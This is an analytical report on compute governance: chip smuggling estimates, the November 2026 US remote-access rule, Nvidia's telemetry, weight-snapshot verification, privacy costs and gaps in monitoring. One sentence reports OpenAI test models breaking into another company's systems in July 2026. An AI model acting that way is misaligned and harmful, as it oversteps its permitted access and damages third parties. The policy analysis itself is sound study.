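Chinese purchasing records reveal some of the final buyers of restricted chips. C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, read contracts that universities and research institutes signed between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Its report *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) identifies at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million. The buyers often obtained them through regional resellers that had no licence to sell Nvidia products, and as small items in large orders from many vendors. One state-owned institute bought four A100s, which the United States has restricted since 2022, for a communications platform.

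C4ADS also uses trade data to follow shipments. In September, C4ADS (2026) reported 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total.

These records are useful because they name the goods and often the companies. But they cover very little of the trade, because C4ADS can only count chips that a document explicitly mentions. The 56 chips show that restricted hardware reaches Chinese institutions through ordinary purchasing, but they don't show how much of it does.

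#### Estimates of the total

Three published estimates are meant to include undetected smuggling. One comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, and another from ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
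| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

If Epoch's central estimate is right, smuggled chips would provide about a third of all the AI computing power in China. At the top of the range, they would provide more than half. The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method.

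Epoch estimates the total in two ways. The first starts with the alleged diversions, discounts them for false or exaggerated claims, and scales up the result to include undetected cases, which gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell and adds chips that buyers import without a middleman, which gives about 700,000. The final estimate combines the two, with more weight on the first.

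The greatest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, which no public evidence can settle. Epoch's central estimate is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases had reached China, the total smuggled would be 520,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.3 million at 10%, and about 160,000 at 80%.

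### How well the existing tools work

An export licence gives the government a record of the buyer and destination before a chip leaves. But exporters didn't need one for much of the trade. Until November 2026, the requirement covered shipments to about 40 countries, and shipments anywhere to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia were not among the 40. If a Malaysian buyer didn't appear to have a Chinese parent, the US Commerce Department might have no application on file.

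The rule that took effect on 19 November adds those four countries and Brazil. US-headquartered companies can still ship to their own sites there without a licence but must send monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia plans to keep its own records. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

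Screening buyers against blacklists works only for companies that someone has already identified, which can take a long time, as it did with Megaspeed. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 but didn't ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). In June 2025, federal agents visited Megaspeed and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. Commerce added it to the Entity List seventeen months later.

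Even the "no sell" list may not have stopped the shipments. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, kept receiving large shipments for eight months. Nvidia responded that it had Commerce's permission to supply Megaspeed. Speedmatrix is now on the Entity List too. A directory of owners and their parent companies would at least have shown every seller the connection between the two companies.

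Inspectors can visit after delivery to check whether the chips arrived, but they need to know exactly which chips to ask for. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025 and later reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. If half the real servers were missing, inspectors who switched on five servers at random and had the chips prove their identity would have had a 97% chance of exposing the scheme.

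People inside a scheme may know about it long before an inspector does. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would give whistleblowers who report export violations a share of the resulting fines. The alleged Super Micro scheme involved brokers, executives at Company-1 and a shipping company, so quite a few people could have reported it. A reward may persuade a warehouse worker to come forward, but it is worth little if the guilty party is a shell company that can't pay the fine. Whistleblowers outside the United States may also be hard to protect from their employers.

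### Why ownership doesn't show use

Even a perfect directory of chip owners would not show which customers rented the chips. The estimates of smuggling leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because those chips never enter China.

Such renting was legal for most of 2026, and large Chinese companies did it openly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Tencent had agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. An owner directory would have correctly listed those chips under the Japanese company, but it wouldn't have shown Tencent's access to them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called renting "a path of least resistance" for companies that couldn't import the chips.

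The cloud provider is well placed to identify the real user, since it knows how many chips each customer rents and who pays. Customer checks are similar to banks' checks. The provider identifies the customer, finds out which company ultimately owns it, and checks again if the ownership or the amount of computing changes.

BIS had already warned suppliers in May 2025 to be suspicious if a cloud company trained models for Chinese customers, because the models might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The warning didn't limit how much computing power a Chinese company could rent for other purposes.

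#### The rule of 19 November 2026

Under the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, suppliers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to a company from a restricted country. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, including China.

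The limit of 12 million TPP is the peak computing power of about 750 H100s. Running at full speed for a year, these chips would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 21 times as many chips running for a year. Tencent's 15,000 B200s have more than forty times the computing power set by the limit.

The rule deals with several ways of avoiding the limit:

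- Computing power counts towards the limit even if the Chinese company rents it through an intermediary. According to Katten, this includes customers that train or provide models for such a company.
- Data centres that share work or computing resources count as one.
- An operator also needs permission if it starts serving such a customer after the chips are already installed.
- If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier can't claim ignorance. Katten says the law will presume that it knew about the forbidden use.

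Operators that already supply more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will decide case by case, so some existing contracts may continue.

The limit is much easier to apply to one provider than to a customer who rents from several. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated cloud companies, and each would see only its own contract. If the customer connected the chips for a single training run, the sites might well count as linked, but a provider might not know about the others. Regulators would have to compare the providers' customer lists, as the rule does not create a central register of who rents how much.

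Customer checks also reveal little about how customers use the chips. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products in an online shop. A provider can confirm that its customer runs an online shop, but the customer could use 5,000 chips for recommendations during the day and train a language model on them at night.

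## What would monitoring reveal about chip owners, and to whom?

All the systems described so far take some information from chip owners. To pass a customer check, a cloud company must say who its customers are, and to account for a weight snapshot, a developer must keep a copy of its weights. Whether owners accept these systems will depend on what the information reveals, who holds it and how much damage a leak would do. States have historically insisted that inspections not expose security secrets and, to a lesser extent, trade secrets, according to research that Baker and colleagues cite.

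| System | What it collects | Who receives it | What they could infer | What a leak would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | Hashes of the weights; full copies and training transcripts | The Verifier gets the hashes; the owner keeps the rest and opens it only in the trusted cluster | From the hashes, the size of each run; from the copies, almost everything about the model | Hashes: a rival learns the developer's plans. Copies: the model itself |
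| Location signals | Signed replies and their delays | Whoever runs the landmark servers, and possibly a government | The country or region, and which chips never reply | Little for a cloud company; possible exposure of a secret military site |
| Fleet telemetry | Power use, temperature, activity, errors, firmware versions, serial numbers, network addresses | The customer, through a service that Nvidia runs | How busy the chips are, when large jobs start, and usually the country | Business secrets, and a guide for hackers to machines with outdated firmware |
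| Ownership register | Chip identifiers, owners, sales and losses | One government or a group of governments | Each owner's total computing power and how fast it is growing | The size of a company's or an army's AI programme |

How much a government needs to learn about chip owners depends on the rule it is enforcing. Baker and colleagues point out that an inspector could enforce a limit on how many chips an owner may hold without learning anything about what the chips are used for. But enforcing a rule on training data or on a model's dangerous abilities requires at least indirect access to the owner's most valuable secrets.

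### How confidential are weight snapshots?

Shavit says his scheme would not force developers to disclose their models or training data, because the Verifier sees only hashes. This is convincing for the weights, because a shard contains too many values for anyone to guess them all and check the guess against the hash.

Training data are easier to guess. The owner also reports a hash for each item of data, and much of the text in a typical dataset is public. A Verifier could compute the hash of a well-known novel, or of a stolen document, and look for it among the reported hashes. A match would show that the model had trained on that text, provided both sides had divided it in the same way. The owner could prevent this by adding a secret random number to each item before hashing it, and disclosing the number only inside the trusted cluster.

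The number of hashes also lets the Verifier easily work out how many chips a training run used, if the owner reports every hash and matches each one to a run. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, a run on 15,900 chips produces about 1,590 hashes a day. Dates on the hashes would show when the run began and ended. Shavit adds that the owner may have to disclose how far the weights moved between checkpoints, so that the Verifier can choose which segments to re-run.

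#### Storing the copies

A developer that trains on its own chips already keeps checkpoints of its models, so snapshots add more copies of a secret it has to protect anyway. Snapshots are harder to keep private on rented chips. In Shavit's scheme, the Prover is both the chip owner and the developer, and the host processor saves the weights to storage that the Prover controls. If a developer rents from a neocloud, the neocloud might end up holding pieces of its customer's model, which confidential computing is meant to prevent. The chip could encrypt each copy so that only the customer could read it, but an inspector might then need help from a customer that had stopped renting the chips months earlier.

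The training transcript may be even more sensitive because it includes the data. Baker and colleagues mention medical records and classified intelligence, and warn that storing such material for inspectors could conflict with data protection rules. Some AI companies also let customers opt out of any retention of the data they enter into a model. Possible remedies include encrypting the data, keeping it in the owner's country, storing only a random sample and deleting everything after a few days. Quick deletion would not work with Shavit's scheme, in which an inspector may find a hash on a chip long after the firmware wrote it.

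#### Opening them in the trusted cluster

The owner eventually has to load the real weights and data into the trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the Verifier supplies and operates the computers, while guards the Prover trusts control the space around them. These guards block unauthorised cables and radio signals, check that nobody leaves with a storage device, and watch what appears on the screens. Somebody could still bribe a guard, but owners run the same risk in their own data centres. Shavit would also give the cluster no permanent storage, so it couldn't keep the data after the check.

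This kind of access has precedents. The US Census Bureau runs secure centres where researchers can work with confidential data. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to run confidential safety tests on AI, in a trial with the AI company Anthropic and the privacy software organisation OpenMined. In both cases the parties had little reason to attack each other, unlike two rival states. The hardware also has security flaws. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technology.

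The best protection is to limit what leaves the cluster. A model with a trillion weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 16 trillion bits. A test that reports only "pass" or "fail" releases one bit, so a Verifier could not smuggle the model out through the results. Even with kilobyte-long reports, it would take two billion of them to hold the model. But a few kilobytes might be enough to describe a valuable training technique or reproduce some of the data.

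If the owner knew exactly what each test did, it could look for such leaks more easily, but it could also prepare false records that would pass. Shavit therefore wants Verifiers to keep some tests secret. A compromise would be a fixed program that lets the Verifier's tests run the model but not read individual weights.

Unclear results would also make these limits harder to keep. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and if necessary get longer reports from the tests. The last step would be to let the Verifier's staff read the owner's code directly, which would end its confidentiality. The owner would have to agree, but refusing might look like guilt. A Verifier that wanted the code would therefore have a motive to treat an innocent discrepancy as suspicious. The two sides could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on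 which results justify each step.

### When is a location sensitive?

A cloud company loses little if someone confirms which country its chips are in. It usually advertises its data centres' locations, because customers want short delays and may have to keep their data in a particular country. A rival would learn nothing new from a delay measurement that places a chip within 1,000 km of Singapore.

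A defence ministry may not want other governments to know that it has AI chips, let alone where they are. A radius of 100 km may be enough to tell which of a few known bases holds the chips, though it is far too wide to identify a building. Regular measurements could also show that the ministry had moved its chips. The network address may reveal more than the measured delay, since public records often link addresses to organisations.

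For an air-gapped site, connecting to a landmark server is a bigger problem than revealing the site's location, because the connection would open a route to the outside. Keeping chips offline can still reveal something about them. If a government has bought 20,000 H100s and 15,000 of them respond from ordinary data centres, anyone with lists of the chips purchased and the chips that responded knows that 5,000 are somewhere else. Those 5,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days at full speed.

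An audit avoids the network connection but brings an inspector into the building. In nuclear arms control, the host country's representatives accompany inspectors at all times, and Baker and colleagues suggest the same for AI. Taking the chips to a neutral site, as Shavit suggests, would keep the inspector out. The ownership register needs only the owner's name, not an address. The Chip Security Act would allow the US Commerce Department to keep a more revealing record, which would include each exported chip's location and current user. If a foreign army bought American chips, the US government could have a list of where the army used them.

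### What do Nvidia's customers control?

By default, Fleet Intelligence does not require customers to share their chips' location with Nvidia or the US government, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube del sudeste* (2026). A Nvidia spokesperson had earlier said that regulators who wanted the data would contact users directly. In its announcement of 30 November 2026, Nvidia still describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool customers use to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, which would leave customers holding the evidence and deciding when to show it.

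That choice matters much less when the tool is compulsory, because a neocloud outside the United States can no longer avoid creating the evidence by not installing the software. It could still refuse to show an auditor its records, but the auditor would know they existed and could draw conclusions from the refusal. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) describes the change as making location checks a permanent duty after the sale. Nvidia's announcement doesn't specify whether an audit would cover only the chips' current location or also their past movements.

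The software also sends the server's public network address to Nvidia's cloud service, which may give Nvidia a good clue to the server's location even if the customer has not agreed to share it. Customers can read the published code to see what data leaves their servers, but the code doesn't show which Nvidia employees can look at that data afterwards.

Telemetry can also show what kind of work the chips are doing. If several thousand chips at one site go from nearly idle to constantly busy on the same day and stay that way for weeks, a large training run has probably started. The data does not show what the model is for.

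For a neocloud, the same figures show how much of its capacity it has failed to rent out, which would be useful to a lender or a competitor. Nvidia has its own interest in them, because it supplies the neocloud's chips and also reports running hundreds of thousands of its own in DGX Cloud, its cloud service. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has misused customers' data. But customers could once avoid the risk by declining the tool, and now they have to rely on Nvidia's internal rules.

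The US government might obtain the data without asking the customer. The June text of the Chip Security Act would let it demand information from Nvidia, regardless of the company's promises about customer control.

### The dispute over backdoors

Some governments and buyers also fear that monitoring features could let an outsider interfere with their chips through a backdoor or a kill switch. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal protections, and a kill switch lets someone disable the device remotely.

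The dispute became public in 2025, after members of the US Congress proposed location checks for exported chips. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US limits. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

In a statement the following week, Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Nvidia argued that hackers could use any such feature and that adding one would introduce other weaknesses. The statement was aimed at American politicians and commentators who wanted kill switches, but it also served to reassure Chinese buyers.

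China also objects to monitoring itself. *A New Era for Nvidia's Chips* (2025), a commentary from the investment broker XTB, reports that officials in Beijing think monitoring features could let US government bodies collect data, and suspect that the code could hide controls over the chip. XTB describes these claims as unconfirmed. The concern about data collection is reasonable even without a backdoor, since location checks on exported chips are meant to give US authorities evidence. Confirming the suspicion about hidden controls would require proof that the software does something its maker has not disclosed.

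Supporters of location checks reply that reporting a chip's location is different from disabling the chip. They are technically right, because nothing in the exchange with a landmark server can make the chip stop working.

This may not satisfy a buyer who distrusts the chipmaker, because control over a chip depends mainly on its firmware. Nvidia already holds the key that signs this firmware, so it could issue an update that slowed the chips down, whether or not they reported their location. The location check would give it a way to choose which chips to slow down. A later law could combine location checks with such slowdowns, as Bill Foster's planned bill on operating licences suggests. Reporting a chip's location is different from disabling the chip, but a change to the law or the firmware could link the two.

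Baker and colleagues describe a licensing system that would preserve it more reliably. Each chip would need regular permission to run, granted by a small group of chips belonging to the owner. The Verifier would monitor all communication with that group, so it would know about every licence, but it could not refuse one. The owner would keep backup licensing chips in secure places in case anyone sabotaged the first group.

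#### How the 2026 policy fits

Nvidia's new requirement is consistent with its August 2025 statement. Nvidia has published the code for the Fleet Intelligence agent, so the software isn't secret, and it can't switch off a chip. Nvidia has changed its position only on whether use should be compulsory. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* calls the November policy a major shift for Huang, who had long lobbied Washington to limit chip exports to China as little as possible.

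If Nvidia punished a neocloud by refusing to sell it more chips, the chips it already had would keep running, so this power is much weaker than the one China's regulator asked about.

### Fewer restrictions or more control?

The designers of flexHEG, the proposed guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure, argue that monitoring could make government control less intrusive overall. If a chip could prove that its owner was following the rules, governments would have less need for blanket export bans or inspections of the owner's records.

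Under a ban, a hospital in a restricted country gets no advanced chips, even if it only wants to analyse X-rays. If the chips were monitored instead, the hospital could do this work, though it would give up some privacy. Baker and colleagues note that US controls on high-end chips covered more than a dozen countries in 2025 and affected harmless uses as well as the military ones they targeted. Monitoring would also benefit American chipmakers, because they could sell to more customers.

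The argument depends on governments lifting restrictions in exchange for monitoring. In November 2026, monitoring was added to restrictions instead of replacing them. The new licence requirements and Nvidia's rule for foreign neoclouds came within eleven days of each other. The comparison isn't entirely fair to flexHEG, because Fleet Intelligence can't prove what a chip has computed. But it shows that a government can accept more monitoring without offering buyers anything in return.

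Critics of monitoring can also point to the power it gives whoever runs it. Baker and colleagues, who favour verification, warn that it could centralise information and power. Nvidia supplies the chips, signs their firmware, runs the telemetry service and inspects customers' sites. Nvidia already sets some rules of its own. In 2026 it asked buyers not to rent more than half of their computing capacity to Chinese companies, according to Infobae. For most of that year, US law set no such limit.

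The November changes also bring Nvidia closer to the US government. Its new global intelligence and national security team, made up of people with government experience, is to work with the intelligence community. This may make foreign customers worry about their telemetry, even if the team never has access to it. The new vice president, the chief security officer and the chief compliance officer will all report to Huang. According to Infobae, Reuters suggested that this could raise concerns about how much power the chief executive holds. The compliance officer will also report to the board, which set up its own committee on export controls on 17 November.

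Shavit is concerned with a different concentration of power, in private companies that already own huge numbers of AI chips and face little public oversight of what they train. He argues that monitoring would make them answerable to the public and not only to the market. He also considers the scheme non-coercive because it needs the Prover's continuing consent. This fairly describes two states that can each leave a treaty, but not a company whose own government orders it to install the firmware.

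Both concerns can be valid, since monitoring a powerful company gives power to the monitor. Much depends on whether anyone can check the monitor. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, and Shavit wants a group of governments to run the ownership register. Fleet Intelligence has no comparable arrangement, since one company runs it and it supports one government's audits.

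### Personal computers

Shavit deliberately leaves personal devices out of his scheme. He accepts that it would not stop people from using a gaming computer to run a dangerous model that somebody else trained, or to train a small one. Preventing this through hardware would mean watching how individuals use their own computers, which he calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". He also sees the limit as a protection against authoritarian governments, which couldn't use the scheme to police small-scale training.

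The exclusion is practical as well as ethical. By Shavit's figures, Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card exchanges data at 64 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100, so training a very large model on gaming cards would be slow and expensive.

If new methods made such training practical, he suggests governments could look for buildings where people had assembled the cards, or regulate the fast network switches needed to connect them. Neither would affect someone with a single gaming computer. But he also raises the possibility of adding monitoring hardware to consumer chips, which would be hard to reconcile with leaving personal devices alone.

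## Which training runs would monitoring miss?

No chip on sale today logs the weights it is training, so for now Shavit's scheme would miss every run. If chipmakers added logging to all their new AI chips, the scheme would still miss runs on chips they had already sold, on consumer graphics cards, and on chips from makers that refused to take part.

### Hardware outside the system

Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might be unable to find many of them or add the necessary features to them. Companies have sold many more since. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025, so chips sold before that year made up about a third of the stock at the end of it, or roughly 7 million of the 22 million H100-equivalents.

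A third is only a rough estimate of the share of chips that could never log weights. Nvidia kept selling older designs after 2024, which raises the true share, but some H100s might need only a firmware update to log them, which would lower it.

If the stock kept tripling every year, chips sold before a logging requirement would provide a third of all computing power one year after it took effect, and a ninth after two years. Their share would shrink only because the total grew, and they could still do as much computing as before. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) argues that enough untracked chips could undermine a limit on training even if governments tracked most of the world's stock. Running at full speed, 1% of those 7 million H100-equivalents could perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's training run, in under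 three months.

Older chips are easier to find and count when many are in one place. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The other 29%, more than 6 million H100-equivalents, belongs to many more owners, some of whom hold smuggled chips. Barnett writes that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand.

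Developers may also be able to spread a training run over many small sites. Rahman (2026) therefore recommends, in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, that developers be required to register any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power or memory (1,280 gigabytes).

#### Consumer graphics cards

Epoch AI counts only data-centre chips, and there appears to be no public estimate of consumer graphics cards' share of world computing power. That share would be a poor measure of the risk, because the cards are scattered across millions of homes and exchange data slowly. Shavit adds that they generally use more energy than data-centre chips for the same work, and that licence terms often keep them out of data centres.

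Consumer cards could become a more serious gap in monitoring as they improve. Baker and colleagues note that consumer products may someday have the computing power of today's industrial chips. They therefore define large-scale computing as thousands of high-end chips running for several months, whatever counts as high-end at the time.

#### Chips designed and made in China

Chinese chips supply only a few per cent of the world's new computing power, though published figures measure different things. In Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Huawei accounts for 132,000 of the roughly 4.5 million H100-equivalents shipped in the last quarter of 2025, or about 3%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts its estimate for 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The trade publication DIGITIMES expects all Chinese makers together to ship 2.1 million high-end chips in 2026, about 13%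 of the world market.

The 13% probably counts chips rather than computing power, which would explain much of the difference. Nvidia shipped about 65% of the computing power in Voronoi's ranking. If Huawei produces 4% as much as Nvidia, and the other Chinese makers together match Huawei, Chinese chips will provide about 5% of the computing power added in 2026.

The share may not grow soon, because Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory. Without foreign memory, its output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as its domestic supply, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

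Even 3% is enough for a large training run. Huawei would produce about 530,000 H100-equivalents a year at its late-2025 rate, and these could perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in eleven days. A treaty between the United States and China would have to cover these chips, but they don't run Nvidia's firmware. China would have to add the logging itself, and the United States would then have the same doubts about Huawei that China has about Nvidia.

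### How better algorithms shrink the run that matters

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, for example by improving the model's design. Rules on training use the size of a run as a stand-in for what the model can do, so governments would have to keep lowering the size limit to cover models of the same ability.

Barnett quotes estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, a developer would need 1/9 of the original computing power at the low end of that range and 1/3,600 at the high end.

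In the earlier example, about 1,500 inspections a year gave a 90% chance of catching a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP among ten million chips. That number rises roughly in proportion as the threshold falls:

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Equivalent run after two years, in FLOP | Inspections per year | Inspectors, at 1,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 13,500 | 14 |
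| Sixfold | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 54,000 | 54 |
| Sixtyfold | 1.4 × 10²³ | 5.4 million | 5,400 |

A small agency could keep up with a threefold or sixfold fall. With a sixtyfold fall, inspectors would need to make more than one visit a year for every two chips in the world, and random sampling would save little work.

The table is also based on a constant world stock of chips, and a growing stock would make the run harder to find. If total computing power tripled in each of the two years, as it did in 2025, the number of inspections would rise to about 120,000 for a threefold fall and 490,000 for a sixfold fall. The IAEA's 280 inspectors could manage 120,000 inspections but not 490,000.

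Algorithmic progress may not continue at past rates. It would probably slow if developers had less computing power for experiments. It could also speed up. Barnett expects models that can automate AI research to find better algorithms quickly.

The growth of the largest training runs creates pressure to raise the compute limit. Ansari reports that their size has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. A higher limit spares ordinary developers from rules meant for the most advanced models, but it also exempts models that match the abilities of earlier, regulated ones. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train such models every year, so a single limit can't follow both trends.

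Barnett proposes restricting some AI research as well, which he thinks would probably be necessary for governments to hold back AI for more than a few months. Inspectors would keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. He points out that relatively few people can advance the most capable models, so others might notice if they disappeared into a secret project. This would be far more intrusive than logging what chips do, and states would have trouble proving to one another that they had no secret research programme.

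### Reinforcement learning and the line between training and use

Rules on training assume that an inspector can tell training a model from running it. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the model produces much of its own training data, and a chip generating that data does the same kind of work as one answering customers' questions. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an informal forum post, generating and scoring answers takes up a large fraction of the computing in reinforcement learning.

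A rule has to define which computing counts toward the size of a training run. Suppose a reinforcement-learning run takes 10²⁶ FLOP and 80% of that goes into generating answers. If the rule counts only the computing that changes the weights, the run's official size is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the rule counts the answers too, the inspector has to find out which answers the developer used for training. A developer might also decide in June to train on answers that its model gave to customers in March, and the computing from March would then become part of a training run.

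If a chip only generates answers, a snapshot of its weights would not show whether those answers went to a customer or back into training. Methods that classify a chip's work from outward signs have a bigger problem, because the weights on such a chip don't change between updates. An inspector who looked for constantly changing weights would conclude that the chip was serving customers, even if its answers were being used for training.

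A model can also become more capable without further training. Current "reasoning" models often give better answers when they run for longer, so the size of the training run doesn't fully determine what a model can do. Barnett thinks governments may have to monitor inference, or the use of trained models, if longer running times make them dangerous, though running them that long might take so much computing power that only large, already monitored clusters could do it. Scher and Thiergart likewise accept that international rules may have to shift from pre-training, in which a model first learns from a huge collection of existing data, to later training or inference.

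Baker and colleagues avoid part of the problem by checking that an owner can account for all large-scale computing, whether it trains models or runs them. An owner then gains little by calling a training run something else, since it has to show what the chips did either way. The drawback is that inspectors must also check computing done for customers, so the checks involve far more private data than they would under a rule on training alone.

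### Looking for undeclared data centres

A Verifier that inspects only registered chips also needs a way to find undeclared sites. Rahman thinks sites for the most advanced training are too large to escape satellite images and power-grid monitoring. Ansari adds that infrared images can reveal an undeclared site's heat.

A training site is easier to spot when its owner wants to finish quickly, because a faster run draws more power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power demand of 15 million H100 equivalents at more than 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts each. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would draw about 130 megawatts if it took a month and about 11 megawatts if it took a year. The 130-megawatt site fits Rahman's description much better, since many ordinary data centres use more than 11 megawatts. If algorithms became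 three times as efficient each year, then after two years an equally capable model could be trained over a year with little more than 1 megawatt.

Satellite images can show a building's size and when work on it began, but not how many chips are inside or what they compute. Power readings are more useful for ruling out a violation than for showing one. A site that never draws more than 1 megawatt could perform only about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year at the same efficiency, so it could not have completed a run ten times as large in that time. High power use is much weaker evidence of a violation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based methods would wrongly identify other heavy computing as AI training.

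Spies and informants could fill some of the gaps. The forum post on slowing AI training puts the median error in past intelligence estimates of hidden military assets, such as tanks and warheads, at about 15%, though it suggests that computing power will probably be easier to count than missiles. If a country had two million H100-equivalents, a 15% error would be 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in less than three weeks. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, and finding hidden data centres as a separate task from checking declared ones.

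Barnett points out that a state may register all its chips honestly and still be unable to convince a rival that it has, because it won't let foreign inspectors into secret military sites that might contain more.

### What perfect monitoring would still miss

Even if every AI chip in the world kept reliable logs and inspectors found every forbidden training run, people could still cause harm with models trained without breaking any rule on large-scale training.

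Monitoring would miss small training runs. Shavit gives the example of image-recognition software for terrorist drones, which doesn't need a large model. Fine-tuning an existing model also takes far less computing than training it from scratch. One proposed treaty that Rahman discusses would ban fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could reach that limit in 72 days, and many harmful changes to a model would take only a small fraction of that computing.

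Chip monitoring also can't recall a model once its weights have spread. Barnett puts the weights of the largest openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A government could order a developer to delete a dangerous model, but other states couldn't reliably confirm that every copy was gone. Barnett therefore thinks preventing dangerous training would be far easier than controlling the finished models.

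Monitoring for illegal training runs would also miss the misuse of lawful models. A criminal can ask a legally trained model to help break into a bank, and the chips running it would record nothing forbidden. Lawful models can also be involved in accidents, as when OpenAI's test models broke into another company's systems in July 2026. No law had prohibited training them. Preventing such cases depends on testing, security and controls on what users can do. Shavit's scheme could help only with testing, by giving inspectors a verified copy of the model.

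### Are frontier runs the ones that matter most?

Shavit replies that the most advanced training runs may still matter most, because new abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, before society has had time to adapt to them. These runs are also the easiest to catch. If the largest runs grow as fast as the world's stock of chips, each one uses the same share of the total, so the number of inspections needed to find it doesn't rise.

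The largest AI companies' spending supports the first part of this argument, since they would be unlikely to buy so many chips if they could get the same results with a few. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that the most advanced development still required thousands of specialised chips, even after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its efficient R1 model.

But an ability that first appears in frontier models later takes less compute to train. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 15,900 H100s for a year. If the compute needed for the same ability fell threefold each year, then after about two and a half years an owner with 1,000 H100s could train an equally capable model in a year. The wait would be about eighteen months with a sixfold yearly fall, and about eight months with a sixtyfold one. Monitoring the frontier therefore gives governments and companies time to prepare, and how much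 this helps depends on whether they use it, for example to repair the software flaws that a new model could exploit.

Automated research, a concern Barnett raises, could shorten this period further. A model can speed up AI research while running on chips that are not training anything. If inspectors allowed a lawful frontier run that produced such a model, the model would make a limit on later training runs less useful.

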